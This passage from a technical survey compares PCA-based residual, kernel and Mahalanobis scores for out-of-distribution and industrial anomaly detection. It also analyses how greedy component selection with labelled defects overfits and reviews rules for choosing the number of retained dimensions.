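| Textures | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.811 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.636 | 0.839 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.915 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.845 | 0.893 |

ViM beat both of its parts on all four datasets, averaging 0.909 compared with 0.841 for the residual and 0.785 for energy. The comparison on ImageNet-O is somewhat unfair to energy, because its images were selected to fool detectors, and all the scores based on a classifier's outputs did badly on it. On iNaturalist, where the residuals are shortest, two methods that use the classifier's outputs did better than ViM.

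With a vision transformer, ViM averaged 0.962, compared with 0.949 for energy and 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance. The smaller gain makes sense because the transformer has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its logits can retain all the information in the features.

Adding the residual can also make detection worse. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later compared ViM with energy on a ResNet-50. ViM scored 0.967 on textures, where energy scored 0.860. But it did worse than energy on plants and animals and on two collections of scenes, so its average was slightly lower, at 0.858 against 0.862.

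### Why the plain reconstruction error can fail

Guan and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the residual. If θ is the angle between a centred feature vector and its projection onto the subspace, then

‖r(x)‖ = ‖x − μ‖ · sin θ.

The angle is usually smaller for ID inputs because the subspace was fitted to them. But ID vectors also lie farther from the mean, and the two effects partly cancel in the residual. Suppose an ID vector lies 20 units from the mean at an angle of 30°, and an OOD vector lies 14 units away at 45°. Their residuals are almost the same, at 10 and 9.9.

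Guan and colleagues estimated that the squared distance of ResNet-50 features from their mean averages at least 393 for ImageNet images. Their upper estimates of this average for four OOD datasets ranged from 334 to 388. They attribute the gap to individual features varying more on ID data, but do not explain why.

Their remedy is to divide the residual by the length of the whole feature vector. In the example, and with the distance from the mean standing in for that length, the two scores become 0.50 and 0.71. Guan and colleagues found the separation on real data still weak after this step, so they used the ratio ρ(x) = ‖r(x)‖/‖x‖ only to adjust other scores. Combined with energy, for example, the score is

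(1 − ρ(x)) · log(e^{l₁} + … + e^{l_C}),

with high values for ID inputs. The larger the share of the vector that lies outside the subspace, the more the formula reduces the classifier's score.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and 256 of 2,048 components, this adjustment lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 49.5%. It also lowered the average for ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, from 31.4% to 18.7%. ReAct's largest gain was on textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.3% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10, where detection was already good, the results were mixed. With a ResNet-34, the adjustment raised ReAct's AUROC from 0.939 to 0.946 but also raised its FPR95 from 25.9% to 27.5%.

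### Kernel PCA: bending the space before projecting

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) suspected that a linear subspace can't separate ID from OOD features. Kernel PCA transforms the features nonlinearly, then runs ordinary PCA on the result. They based their transformations on KNN, which works well with Euclidean distances between unit vectors.

Their simpler detector, CoP, scales each vector to length 1 before PCA. The other, CoRP, adds a transformation that makes the similarity of two scaled vectors depend on the distance between them:

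k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

This is the Gaussian kernel, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Computing it for all pairs of 1.28 million ImageNet images would be impractical. CoRP therefore approximates it with M random features,

√(2/M) · cos(ωᵢᵀx + uᵢ), for i = 1 to M,

where each ωᵢ is a random vector from a normal distribution and each uᵢ a random number between 0 and 2π. Inner products of these new vectors approximate the kernel. With a ResNet-50, M was 4,096, so the method doubles the number of dimensions before PCA reduces it.

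The table shows average results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual, raw features | 0.575 | 84.4% |
| PCA residual after the Gaussian map only | 0.506 | 94.9% |
| PCA residual after scaling to length 1 (CoP) | 0.839 | 58.4% |
| PCA residual after both steps (CoRP) | 0.875 | 48.6% |
| KNN on vectors of length 1 | 0.850 | 54.0% |

Scaling alone accounts for 26 of the 30 percentage points that CoRP gains over the plain residual. This fits Guan and colleagues' diagnosis and suggests that uneven lengths were a bigger problem than the flatness of the subspace. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) likewise found that, once all feature vectors are scaled to length 1, OOD vectors tend to have longer residuals in both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

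The Gaussian map fails on raw features, probably because squared distances between them are typically in the hundreds. Unless γ is tiny, the similarity of almost any two images is then practically zero, which leaves PCA with no structure to find.

Both detectors are much faster than KNN and need much less storage because they keep a projection instead of the training set. Scoring one ImageNet image took 0.035 milliseconds with CoP, 0.086 with CoRP and 15.6 with KNN. The stored data took up about 22 MiB, 29 MiB and 20 GiB, respectively.

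Fang and colleagues set m by the share of variance explained. They recommend about 90% for CoP, while CoRP on ImageNet worked with much smaller shares. CoRP also adds two settings, M and γ. A larger M improves detection but takes more computation, and γ needs careful tuning for each ID dataset because detection suffers if it is too large or too small. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaced the random features with a Nyström approximation, which is fitted to the training data and comes closer to the exact kernel residual.

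### MaRS: a Mahalanobis distance for residuals

Residual length treats all directions of the residual alike, just as Euclidean distance does with the full feature vector. *MaRS* applies the familiar correction. It estimates the covariance Σᵣ of the residuals of ID inputs and scores a new residual r by

rᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ r.

The residual comes from a small autoencoder that compresses each feature vector to 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It is trained on ID features alone to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. The 384 features come from a vision transformer pre-trained on general images and used without further training, so the procedure needs no class labels.

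The main evidence for weighting the residual comes from pathology. The ID data are small microscope images of dividing and non-dividing cells from the MIDOG benchmark, and the OOD data are images of breast cell samples from the FNAC 2019 collection. Fewer than a third of the principal directions of the ID residuals accounted for over 90% of their variance. On average, a direction in this group therefore had more than 18 times the variance of one outside it.

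For each direction, the experiment then divided the average squared residual of the OOD images by that of the ID test images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions, which barely affect the plain length. This explains how weighting could help, but there was almost no room for improvement on this pair of datasets. The plain length of the same residual already had an AUROC of 0.999 on the far-OOD part of the benchmark, which includes FNAC 2019.

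The harder tests are more informative. The shifts in the table include cells photographed with other devices, cells from other cancers and species, chest X-rays of children instead of adults, and an unfamiliar type of skin lesion.

| Detector | Cells, other device | Cells, near-OOD | Cells, far-OOD | X-rays | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder residual, length | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |
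| PCA residual, length | 0.921 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
| KNN | 0.909 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.926 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
| MaRS | 0.934 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |

The two autoencoder scores give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the weighting. The weighting raised the average AUROC by 4.5 percentage points and lowered FPR95 from 50.7% to 42.7%. On the skin lesions, with 1,535 training images, every method performed close to chance. ViM's average AUROC was only 0.574, far below that of the PCA residual, so adding the outputs of a weak classifier can worsen a good residual score.

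The advantage over Mahalanobis++ is much less certain. The paper reports p < 0.05 from a paired test over three training runs on each of five test sets. But Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run, so these are not 15 independent comparisons. The same kind of test on the five average AUROCs gives p ≈ 0.3.

It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. If PCA produced the residuals, and the inverse covariance covered only the directions they occupy, the MaRS score would be exactly the partial Mahalanobis distance over the trailing directions. An autoencoder usually reconstructs even the leading directions imperfectly, so its residuals vary in every direction. If a linear autoencoder recovered some directions partly and the others not at all, the centred residual would be an invertible linear transformation of the centred feature vector. Such a transformation leaves Mahalanobis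 distances unchanged, so the MaRS score would equal the ordinary marginal Mahalanobis distance. The real autoencoder is nonlinear, so the two scores will differ, but the benchmark does not include the marginal Mahalanobis distance, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Two further tests do distinguish MaRS from Mahalanobis++. On a larger version of the network with 768 features, Mahalanobis++ generally got worse while MaRS held steady. MaRS worked better on features taken before the final normalisation layer, whereas Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual worked better on features taken after it. The paper's explanation is that normalisation evens out the variances and so hides the stable directions MaRS relies on.

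### Where the signal lies in different kinds of images

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, measured separately how well the retained subspace and the discarded residual detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their detector, PRISM, joins features from several layers of a network into one vector and keeps 512 principal components. It multiplies the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace by the squared length of the residual. The table gives AUROC for each factor and for the product.

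| Score | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance inside | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
| Squared residual length | 0.764 | 0.957 | 0.938 |
| Product | 0.899 | 0.949 | 0.957 |

The residual was much weaker on ImageNet but stronger on medical images, where it also beat the product. The product always performed close to the better of the two, which is useful when nobody knows what the OOD data will look like.

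*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) takes the opposite approach to MaRS for near-OOD images, where the leading directions may be the informative ones. It projects an input onto a 16-dimensional subspace for the input's predicted class, computes a Mahalanobis distance there and discards the residual.

Another option is to compare two residuals. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a network together with one subspace for ID data and another for known outliers. The score is the difference between the squared residuals from the two subspaces. An input therefore counts as OOD if the outlier subspace fits it better, even if the ID subspace also fits it fairly well. The method requires retraining the network, and the outlier subspace may not suit other kinds of OOD data.

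### Whether these scores depend less on m

A bad choice of m can hurt both ordinary truncation, which discards any signal beyond component m, and a pure residual score, which discards any signal in the first m components. Weighting the residual by its variances doesn't remove the problem. When Rippel and colleagues kept too few trailing components on product defects, they lost much of the accuracy at one network level.

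Scores that combine both sides have an advantage because a direction that crosses the boundary still contributes to the score, though with a different weight. With PRISM, average AUROC was 0.931 at m = 128, 0.935 at both 256 and 512, and 0.930 at 768. The choice of m mattered more on medical images, where FPR95 rose from 21% at m = 512 to 25% at m = 768. Krumpl and colleagues varied m only for the product, so these results don't show how stable the residual would be alone.

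Wang and colleagues also found that ViM's results changed little over a wide range of m, and Guan and colleagues found the same for their combined score, even with only 70% of the variance in the subspace. Part of this stability comes from the classifier's outputs, which don't depend on m. As m approaches d, Guan and colleagues' score reverts to the score it was meant to improve. In ViM, the constant α grows as the residual shrinks, so the residual keeps its influence until it has almost vanished.

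MaRS could in principle depend on m even less. In the linear case above, the score doesn't depend on the size of the autoencoder's bottleneck, as long as no direction is reconstructed perfectly. But the paper reports results for only one size, 128, so it doesn't show whether this holds for the nonlinear autoencoder.

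## Searching for the best components with labelled anomalies: how selection overfits

PCA, negated PCA and residual scores all choose directions by their variance. With labelled anomalies, one can instead search for the components that detect them best. Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, tried this on the product defects of MVTec AD. When they selected components and tested them on the same images, they got perfect detection in several categories with fewer than 10 components. On defects not used in the search, the results were generally worse, and in some categories little of the gain remained.

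### How the search works

The detector is the one Rippel and colleagues used, including its Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. It uses features from nine levels of EfficientNet-B0, the last four of which have 112, 192, 320 and 1,280 features.

Gula and Bertoldo first whiten the features, so the squared Mahalanobis distance over any set of components is simply the sum of their squared coordinates. PCA and negated PCA (NPCA) each keep one end of the variance spectrum, but the sum can include any components. Since 1,280 components have 2¹²⁸⁰ subsets, nobody can try them all. A greedy search tries a tiny fraction of them, one component at a time:

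1. Forward search starts with no components. It computes the AUROC of each component alone on a set of labelled images and keeps the best one.
2. It then tries adding each remaining component to those already kept, and keeps whichever gives the highest AUROC.
3. It repeats this until it has m components.

Backward search starts with all the components and, at each step, removes the one whose removal leaves the highest AUROC. Neither version undoes an earlier step, so both can miss the best subset. Gula and Bertoldo ran both for every possible m.

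### Perfect scores on the images used for the search

In the first experiment, Gula and Bertoldo used the whole test set both to choose the components and to measure the result. They call this an intentional overfit, meant to show what the best subset could achieve.

Forward search reached an AUROC of 1 with fewer than 10 components for bottles, carpet, hazelnuts, leather, tile, toothbrushes and wood. For bottles, leather, tile and wood, fewer than five were enough at several levels of the network. Across the dataset, 30 to 40 components gave high scores. PCA and NPCA needed many more components to reach their best scores, which were generally much lower.

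With forward search, AUROC typically rises steeply over the first components as m grows, then levels off, often at 1, and finally drops. In some cases, such as screws at the last level, it drops directly after the rise.

### What chance can achieve with 1,280 candidates

A full forward search over 1,280 components makes

1,280 + 1,279 + … + 1 = 819,840

comparisons, all on the same few images. Backward search makes just as many. The calculation for the best of eight settings in the liver experiments shows what to expect from the first step alone. The best of 1,280 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.31 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,280 useless, independent components would have an average AUROC of

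0.5 + 3.31 × √( (a + b + 1) / (12ab) )

on a defective and b sound images. The table applies this to four of the test sets.

| Category | Defective images | Sound images | Standard error | Best useless component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 30 | 12 | 0.100 | 0.83 |
| Bottle | 63 | 20 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Pill | 141 | 26 | 0.062 | 0.70 |
| Cable | 92 | 58 | 0.049 | 0.66 |

*Overfitting Explained* (1997) describes the general error as using the wrong reference distribution. An AUROC of 0.83 would be impressive for one component chosen in advance, but it is average for the best of 1,280 useless ones. Real components are not fully independent on the test images, which lowers this average slightly. With only 100 independent candidates, the best one would still average 0.75 on toothbrushes.

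Later steps add to the overfitting. Summing the ten useless components with the highest individual scores would give an AUROC of roughly 0.95 on the toothbrush images. A greedy search should do even better, because it chooses each component to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A nearly perfect score on this category is therefore weak evidence that the chosen components detect anomalies.

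Chance can't explain all the results. On hazelnuts, with 70 defective and 40 sound images, the same sum of ten useless components would reach only about 0.83. Real signal must also account for much of the perfect scores on leather or tile with fewer than five components. But the first experiment's scores reflect both signal and luck in unknown proportions, so they don't reliably estimate what the best subset could achieve on new images.

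The same doubt applies to a comparison between levels. Gula and Bertoldo found that deeper levels came closer to a perfect score, except on the metal grid, and needed fewer components. They took this as evidence against the common view that the deepest levels are too specialised for the network's original task. However, the last level has 1,280 candidate components and the fourth-last has only 112. A search over more candidates is more likely to find some that score well by chance, so it would tend to reach high scores in fewer steps at the last level even if all levels were equally informative.

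Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found a similar effect in ordinary classification. On 13 datasets, they compared a classifier that used one scale setting for all features with a version that used a separate scale for each, so it could reduce or remove the influence of uninformative features. With the right settings, the flexible version can never do worse, because it includes the simple one as a special case. In practice, it was significantly better on only one dataset. On a heart disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, although it had scored better on the criterion used to choose the settings. That search adjusted only 13 scales, one per feature, using 170 training examples.

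### Why the curve rises and drops

Some of the curve's shape follows from the search procedure. Forward search starts with the components that look best on the labelled images and adds those that look worst last. Once all components are included, every method gives the same score as no selection. A curve that rises above this score must therefore come back down to it, whether or not the later components are harmful on new images.

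*A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* (Reunanen, 2004) shows that a peak in cross-validation accuracy can be misleading. Reunanen ran a forward search over the 40 features of the artificial waveform dataset, using a nearest-neighbour classifier and 1,000 samples. He scored feature subsets by leave-one-out cross-validation, which classifies each sample using all the others. The estimated accuracy peaked at over 79% with 12 features, compared with about 74% with all 40. On the 4,000 samples not used in the search, the 12 features were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full set.

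Reunanen's explanation is that chance inflates the best score more at some subset sizes than at others. There is only one set of 40 features but an enormous number of sets of 12, so the best score found at 12 is inflated more. When he repeated the search with different samples, the average apparent gain was 22 points with a sixteenth of the data and 5 with all of it, while the average real change never exceeded 3 points in either direction. Selection did help one classifier on this dataset, a neural network, for which 10 of the 16 points of apparent gain were real with the full sample.

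Gula and Bertoldo examined the plateau and the drop by replacing components with artificial ones. They kept the components from the rise, or from the rise and the plateau, and filled the remaining places with random noise or random mixtures of the kept components. Noise lowered AUROC faster than the real plateau components did, while the mixtures often kept it close to the plateau. They concluded that the plateau components are largely redundant. The real components in the drop lowered AUROC more than noise did, which they attributed to spurious features.

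Selection could also produce this last result. Among 1,280 useless components, the best would score 0.83 on the toothbrush images by chance and the worst would score 0.17. Forward search adds the worst components last, and on the images that guided the search they do more harm than fresh noise, which has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Adding them to the detector and testing it on different images would show whether they are harmful there too.

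### Whether variance predicts usefulness

Rippel and colleagues had concluded that detecting defects requires the components with little variance in normal images. Gula and Bertoldo found no general relation between a component's variance and when forward search picked it. Useful components had high, low and intermediate variance. Gula and Bertoldo see this as contradicting the assumptions behind both PCA and NPCA. For bottles and tile, though, the order at some levels resembled PCA, with high-variance components first.

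The experiment can hardly test the question at the last level. The toothbrush category has 60 training images, which vary in at most 59 directions. Shrinkage gives the other 1,221 directions the same small variance, so their order is arbitrary and depends on the software. Even hazelnuts, the category with the most training images, have 890 such directions. A search that picks from them will produce a disorderly plot whatever the truth about variance. The levels with 112 and 192 components provide better evidence, because only toothbrushes have too few training images there.

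Chance also affects the ranking at those levels, since with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.1, a component with a true AUROC of 0.60 will often score higher than one with 0.65. From the second step on, the search ranks components by how much they add to those already chosen, rather than by how well each detects defects on its own.

The two sets of results are compatible. Rippel and colleagues compared large groups of components, and the trailing group did somewhat better than the leading one. One group can do better on average even if variance is a poor predictor of how useful any single component is. NPCA can therefore be a reasonable choice for someone without labelled defects, even though it drops some useful components.

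### Testing on other defects

In the second experiment, Gula and Bertoldo selected components using one type of defect and tested them on all the other types in the same category. They repeated this for every type. They left out toothbrushes because the dataset has only one type of toothbrush defect.

The selected components often outperformed PCA and NPCA, as one would expect from a method that uses labels, but they generally did worse than those in the first experiment. The choice of defect type used to guide the search affected the results strongly for capsules but much less for cables.

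In the third experiment, Gula and Bertoldo chose the components using a few defective images of every type, 15 to 21 in total per category, and tested them on the remaining defective images. They repeated each experiment with five random splits. Results were slightly better than when the search used a single defect type and varied less between runs, except for pills and transistors. Carpet and leather each improved substantially over the full feature set at one level. For capsules, metal nuts, pills and screws, the search still selected components that hurt detection of the remaining defects.

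One reason may be that AUROC cannot improve once it reaches 1. With 15 defective and 20 sound images, it depends on the order of only 300 pairs. Once every pair is in the right order, all components that preserve that order score equally, including any that would fail on new images. Gula and Bertoldo suggest trying other criteria. A criterion that also rewards a wide gap between sound and defective images could still distinguish between these components.

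Forward search usually reached a higher maximum score with fewer components. Backward search mostly preserved the performance of the full set and was more consistent, so Gula and Bertoldo consider it the safer choice. This makes sense because removing one component from a detector with a thousand hardly changes it, while the first few steps of a forward search depend on the very noisy scores of single components. When the full set already scored above 0.95, as for cables and zippers, the search often removed many components with little change in the score.

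### Sound images used twice

Even the second and third experiments are too favourable to the search. They tested on new defective images, but reused the defect-free images that had helped select the components. If those defect-free images happen to have unusually small values along some component, new defective images will tend to score higher than they do, even if the component has nothing to do with defects.

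The size of this effect follows from the same assumptions as before. If a component is useless and the search used a defective and b sound images, the expected share of its lucky advantage that carries over to new defective images is

a / (a + b + 1).

The table applies this to the image counts in the third experiment, for the best of 1,280 useless components.

| Category | Defective images in the search | Sound images | AUROC in the search | AUROC on new defects, same sound images |
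|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 15 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Bottle | 15 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Pill | 21 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Cable | 16 | 58 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

If the sound images were also new, all four would fall to 0.50. This overlap may account for some of the advantage over PCA and NPCA in these experiments, since neither method uses the sound test images to choose its components.

### Two ways to overfit

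A search with labelled anomalies can overfit to noise in a small number of images, or to one kind of anomaly. Adding more images of the same kind reduces only the first problem. With 1,000 defective and 1,000 sound images, the best of 1,280 useless components would have an average AUROC of 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5.

The other error remains even with unlimited data. Suppose a detector has 100 components. Scratches shift the features by a squared distance of 20, all in components 1 to 10, and stains shift them by the same amount in components 11 to 20. The AUROC formula from the first section gives the following values.

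| Components kept | Scratches | Stains |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The 10 that detect scratches | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| The 20 that detect either | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A search guided by a million scratched items would correctly choose components 1 to 10, and the detector would then miss stains completely. Li and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in one of their ImageNet networks, where the selection did not transfer to other OOD collections.

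Gula and Bertoldo guided the search with similar numbers of defective images in their second experiment (8 to 26 of one type) and their third (15 to 21 of all types). The improvement from the second to the third suggests that a variety of defects helps, although the two experiments also used different defects for testing. The third experiment still scored lower than the first, partly because the selection was noisy and partly because luck inflated the first experiment's scores.

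Researchers in other areas have met the same problem. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025), on searches for new particles, warns against tuning the feature set on specific signals if the search is meant to find any kind of signal. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that detectors trained on known anomalies generalise less well to new kinds if they treat the known ones as a homogeneous group.

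### A sound way to test a selection

The right test depends on which anomalies the detector must catch. If a factory wants to catch only the defect types it already knows, it can put some images of each type in the selection set and others in the test set. If the detector must also catch new types, the test has to use types that were left out of the selection set.

*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) makes this distinction for detectors trained with a few labelled anomalies. Its "general" setting draws the training anomalies from all types, while its "hard" setting draws them from one type and removes that type from the test. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) treats each type in turn as the only known one, which gives 30 tests on six datasets. In two of the datasets, it leaves out types that have only one to five images, too few for training.

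The number of components m also needs choosing, and this choice can overfit too. A nested procedure handles both choices:

1. Set aside one defect type for the final test, along with some sound images that neither the covariance estimate nor the search has used.
2. Run the search on the other types, leaving out one more type each time. Choose the m with the best average AUROC on the types left out.
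3. Run the search again on all the types except the one set aside, keep m components, and test them on the type and sound images set aside.
4. Repeat the procedure with every type as the final test, and with several random splits of the sound images.

For pills, which have seven defect types, this takes 49 searches per split. The spread between random splits shows how much the results depend on the particular images, and the spread between test types shows whether the chosen components work on other defects. An average over both would hide the failure of a detector that does very well on six types but misses the seventh.

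Cross-validating a detector can't measure the effect of selecting its components if they were selected beforehand on all the data, as the textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains. Cawley and Talbot measured the resulting bias on 13 datasets by tuning a classifier either once on all the data or separately within each fold. Tuning once made the error look lower on every dataset, by up to 1.2 percentage points. A search over hundreds of components has far more freedom to overfit than tuning this classifier, which had only two settings.

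They also found that biased evaluation can favour the methods most prone to overfitting. Comparing greedy search with PCA on the selection data therefore favours greedy search, because PCA has only m to choose. Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, gives the same warning about comparing a more intensive search with a simpler one.

The final test should include the full set of components, random subsets of the same size (like those in PaDiM), and PCA and NPCA with m chosen by the same nested procedure. Another useful control is to repeat the whole search with the labels of the selection images shuffled, because any AUROC it then reaches on those images is due to chance.

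It also helps to plot the test AUROC for every m and mark the value that the nested procedure chose. A broad plateau around that value means a somewhat different m would have done as well. If the only good result is a narrow peak elsewhere, finding it would have required the test data.

Some datasets are too small to split between the search and the test. The toothbrush dataset has one defect type and 12 sound test images, and using half of the images for the search would leave 15 defective and 6 sound ones for the test. The standard error for a useless detector would then be 0.14. Generated defects can supplement the images used for selection, as in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026), but the final test still needs real defects.

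### A search with ten candidates

Selection with labels can work when there are few candidates and the selection and test data are separate. Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt (2026), in *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, looked for anomalies in time series from nine domains, such as medicine and web services. They described short stretches of each series by ten simple statistics and scored how far each statistic lay from its median. For each domain, they selected statistics using labelled tuning series, 48 in total, and tested the selection once on 350 other series.

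Selection raised the average score from 0.435 to 0.529 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A forward search over ten features makes at most 55 comparisons, so it is far less likely than a search over 1,280 components to pick features that score well only by chance. The tuning and test series also came from the same domains, so the selected features did not have to work on an unfamiliar kind of data.

Even there, the search method that scored best on the tuning series in every domain, greedy forward search, had the lowest test score of the three selection methods that Attia El Hili and colleagues compared. The differences were small, at most 0.03. Replacing the ten statistics with a standard library of 22 lowered the score much more, to 0.362, because no search can select a feature that is missing from the candidates.

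## Choosing the number of dimensions without examples of anomalies

Many developers have no labelled anomalies for tuning the number of dimensions m, so they have to choose it using the ID data, artificial anomalies or results on other datasets. Each option involves a guess about what future anomalies will look like.

### Rules that use only the variances

The simplest rules look at the variances along the principal directions, also known as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Suppose a detector has ten directions with variances

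50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The variances add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total. The first four directions hold 93% of the variance and the first five hold 96%, so PCA 95% keeps five. PCA 99% keeps seven. NPCA 1% keeps the last three, which together hold exactly 1%.

Another rule splits the directions where the ratio between successive eigenvalues is largest. Most of the ratios here are close to 2, but the last one is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the rule separates the last direction from the other nine. PCA would then keep those nine, and NPCA would keep only the last.

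Two hypothetical anomalies illustrate how these cuts affect detection. The first moves the feature vector by 1 unit along every direction, which adds 1/λᵢ to the squared Mahalanobis distance for each direction i, from 0.02 for the first direction to 10 for the last. The second exaggerates normal variation, shifting the vector only along the first three directions. The table gives the share of each anomaly's squared shift that remains after each cut.

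| Rule | Directions kept | Equal deviation everywhere | Shift in the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA 95% | First 5 | 4% | 100% |
| PCA 99% | First 7 | 13% | 100% |
| Largest ratio, PCA | First 9 | 42% | 100% |
| Largest ratio, NPCA | Last 1 | 58% | 0% |
| NPCA 1% | Last 3 | 87% | 0% |

Neither anomaly affects the training data, so the spectrum is the same for both. Any rule that uses only the spectrum therefore gives the same m, even though detecting the two anomalies requires opposite choices. Using PCA with a fixed share of variance assumes that anomalies will look like the second one, while using NPCA assumes they will look like the first.

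The number of directions kept also depends on how the variances are estimated. Shrinkage with α = 0.1, the value Talur and colleagues used, changes the ten variances to 46, 23.5, 11.8, 6.4, 3.7, 2.8, 1.9, 1.54, 1.27 and 1.09. PCA 95% then keeps seven directions instead of five, and PCA 99% keeps all ten. NPCA 1% keeps none, because the last direction alone now has more than 1% of the total variance. The largest ratio between consecutive variances moves from the end of the spectrum to between the second and third directions.

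Without shrinkage, the ratio rule fails when there are fewer training images than features. The 60 toothbrush images in MVTec AD vary in 59 directions and not at all in the rest, so the ratio after direction 59 is infinite. The number of images then determines the cut, regardless of what the images show.

### Noise thresholds

Other rules keep only the directions whose variance is too large to be noise. Parallel analysis generates random data with the same number of samples and features, but no correlations between features. It then keeps the leading directions of the real data as long as their eigenvalues exceed those of the random data.

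The comparison is necessary because even pure noise produces unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample. If every feature has a true variance of 1, the largest estimated eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(d/n))².

If features are independent and have unit variance, the largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance matrix is about (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the number of features and n is the number of images. With 272 features and 242 images, as in an average MVTec AD category at level 7 of EfficientNet-B4, this is 4.2. A direction with a smaller eigenvalue could be due to chance.

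The statisticians Gavish and Donoho derived a stricter threshold for data that consist of a few real directions plus equal noise in every direction. When there are as many samples as features, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 4 times the noise variance, and their threshold is 16/3 (about 5.3) times that variance. This threshold minimises the squared error in reconstructing the noise-free data from the kept directions. Neither threshold can be calculated from the ten variances in the example alone, because both also depend on the sample size.

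These rules help decide whether normal inputs vary along a direction by more than noise, but detection depends on whether anomalies differ from normal inputs along it. A direction that contains only faint noise in normal images can be the best one for detecting a scratch. A noise threshold therefore works for anomalies that combine normal variations in unusual ways, but it can discard the signal of all others.

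### How the rules did on product defects

The eigenvalue ratio comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Feature Selection for Anomaly Detection Based on Pretrained Network*. They looked for the most effective network layer and the most useful directions within it, and tested their method on one anomaly detection dataset and one bearing fault dataset. To select directions, they divided the spectrum into three blocks, using two cut points that Gula and Bertoldo describe as heuristic choices.

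With two cuts, a developer can drop the high-variance block, the low-variance block or both. Suppose the cuts in the worked spectrum fall after the third and seventh directions. Dropping the high-variance block then leaves the last seven directions, which hold 13% of the variance. They preserve 99% of the first anomaly's shift but still none of the second's.

The combination of middle and low blocks is NPCA with a particular cutoff. According to Gula and Bertoldo, this combination did best in most of the cases that Lin and colleagues tested. This agrees with Rippel and colleagues' finding that NPCA works on product defects unless it keeps too few directions. But a developer without examples of defects can't tell in advance which combination will do best.

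Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023) tested the eigenvalue ratio and several alternatives more systematically in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*. They used features from nine levels of EfficientNet-B4 on MVTec AD. For each category and level, they ran NPCA with every possible m, plotted the AUROC, and checked how close each rule's choice of m was to the one with the highest AUROC.

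The eigenvalue ratio followed the AUROC curve well for tile and zippers. For carpet and the metal grid it did not, and it tended to keep too many directions. (The formula in the paper lists the eigenvalues from smallest to largest, so the largest ratio would mark the smallest relative jump. On the worked spectrum it would keep the last five directions instead of one. This may be a slip in the notation, but anyone who implements the rule should check the order.)

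Another rule tested whether the normal images follow a bell curve along each direction. It averaged the p-values over the m lowest-variance directions and chose the smallest m whose average was within 1% of the maximum. The chosen m was about right for carpet and tile but far off for the other categories. On cables, this rule lost much more detection performance than the ratio did. This is unsurprising, because normal images can follow a perfect bell curve along a direction in which defects never show.

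Four more rules gave very bad results:

- A fixed share of variance was only a rough guide.
- So was the pseudorank, an estimate of how many directions contain more than noise.
- Muirhead's method produced values that tended to infinity.
- The Levina–Bickel method, which estimates the intrinsic dimension of the data, needed tuning in each case.

None of the rules consistently matched AUROC well. Jiang and colleagues found the eigenvalue ratio the most stable of the rules that use only normal images. Their evidence is mainly curves for selected categories and levels, so it is unclear how much AUROC each rule would lose on average. The best m is also uncertain, because they found it using the test images. These test sets are so small that the peak is partly luck, as in Reunanen's experiments, and a rule can miss it without losing much AUROC.

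### ReMaD: a choice between 95% and 99%

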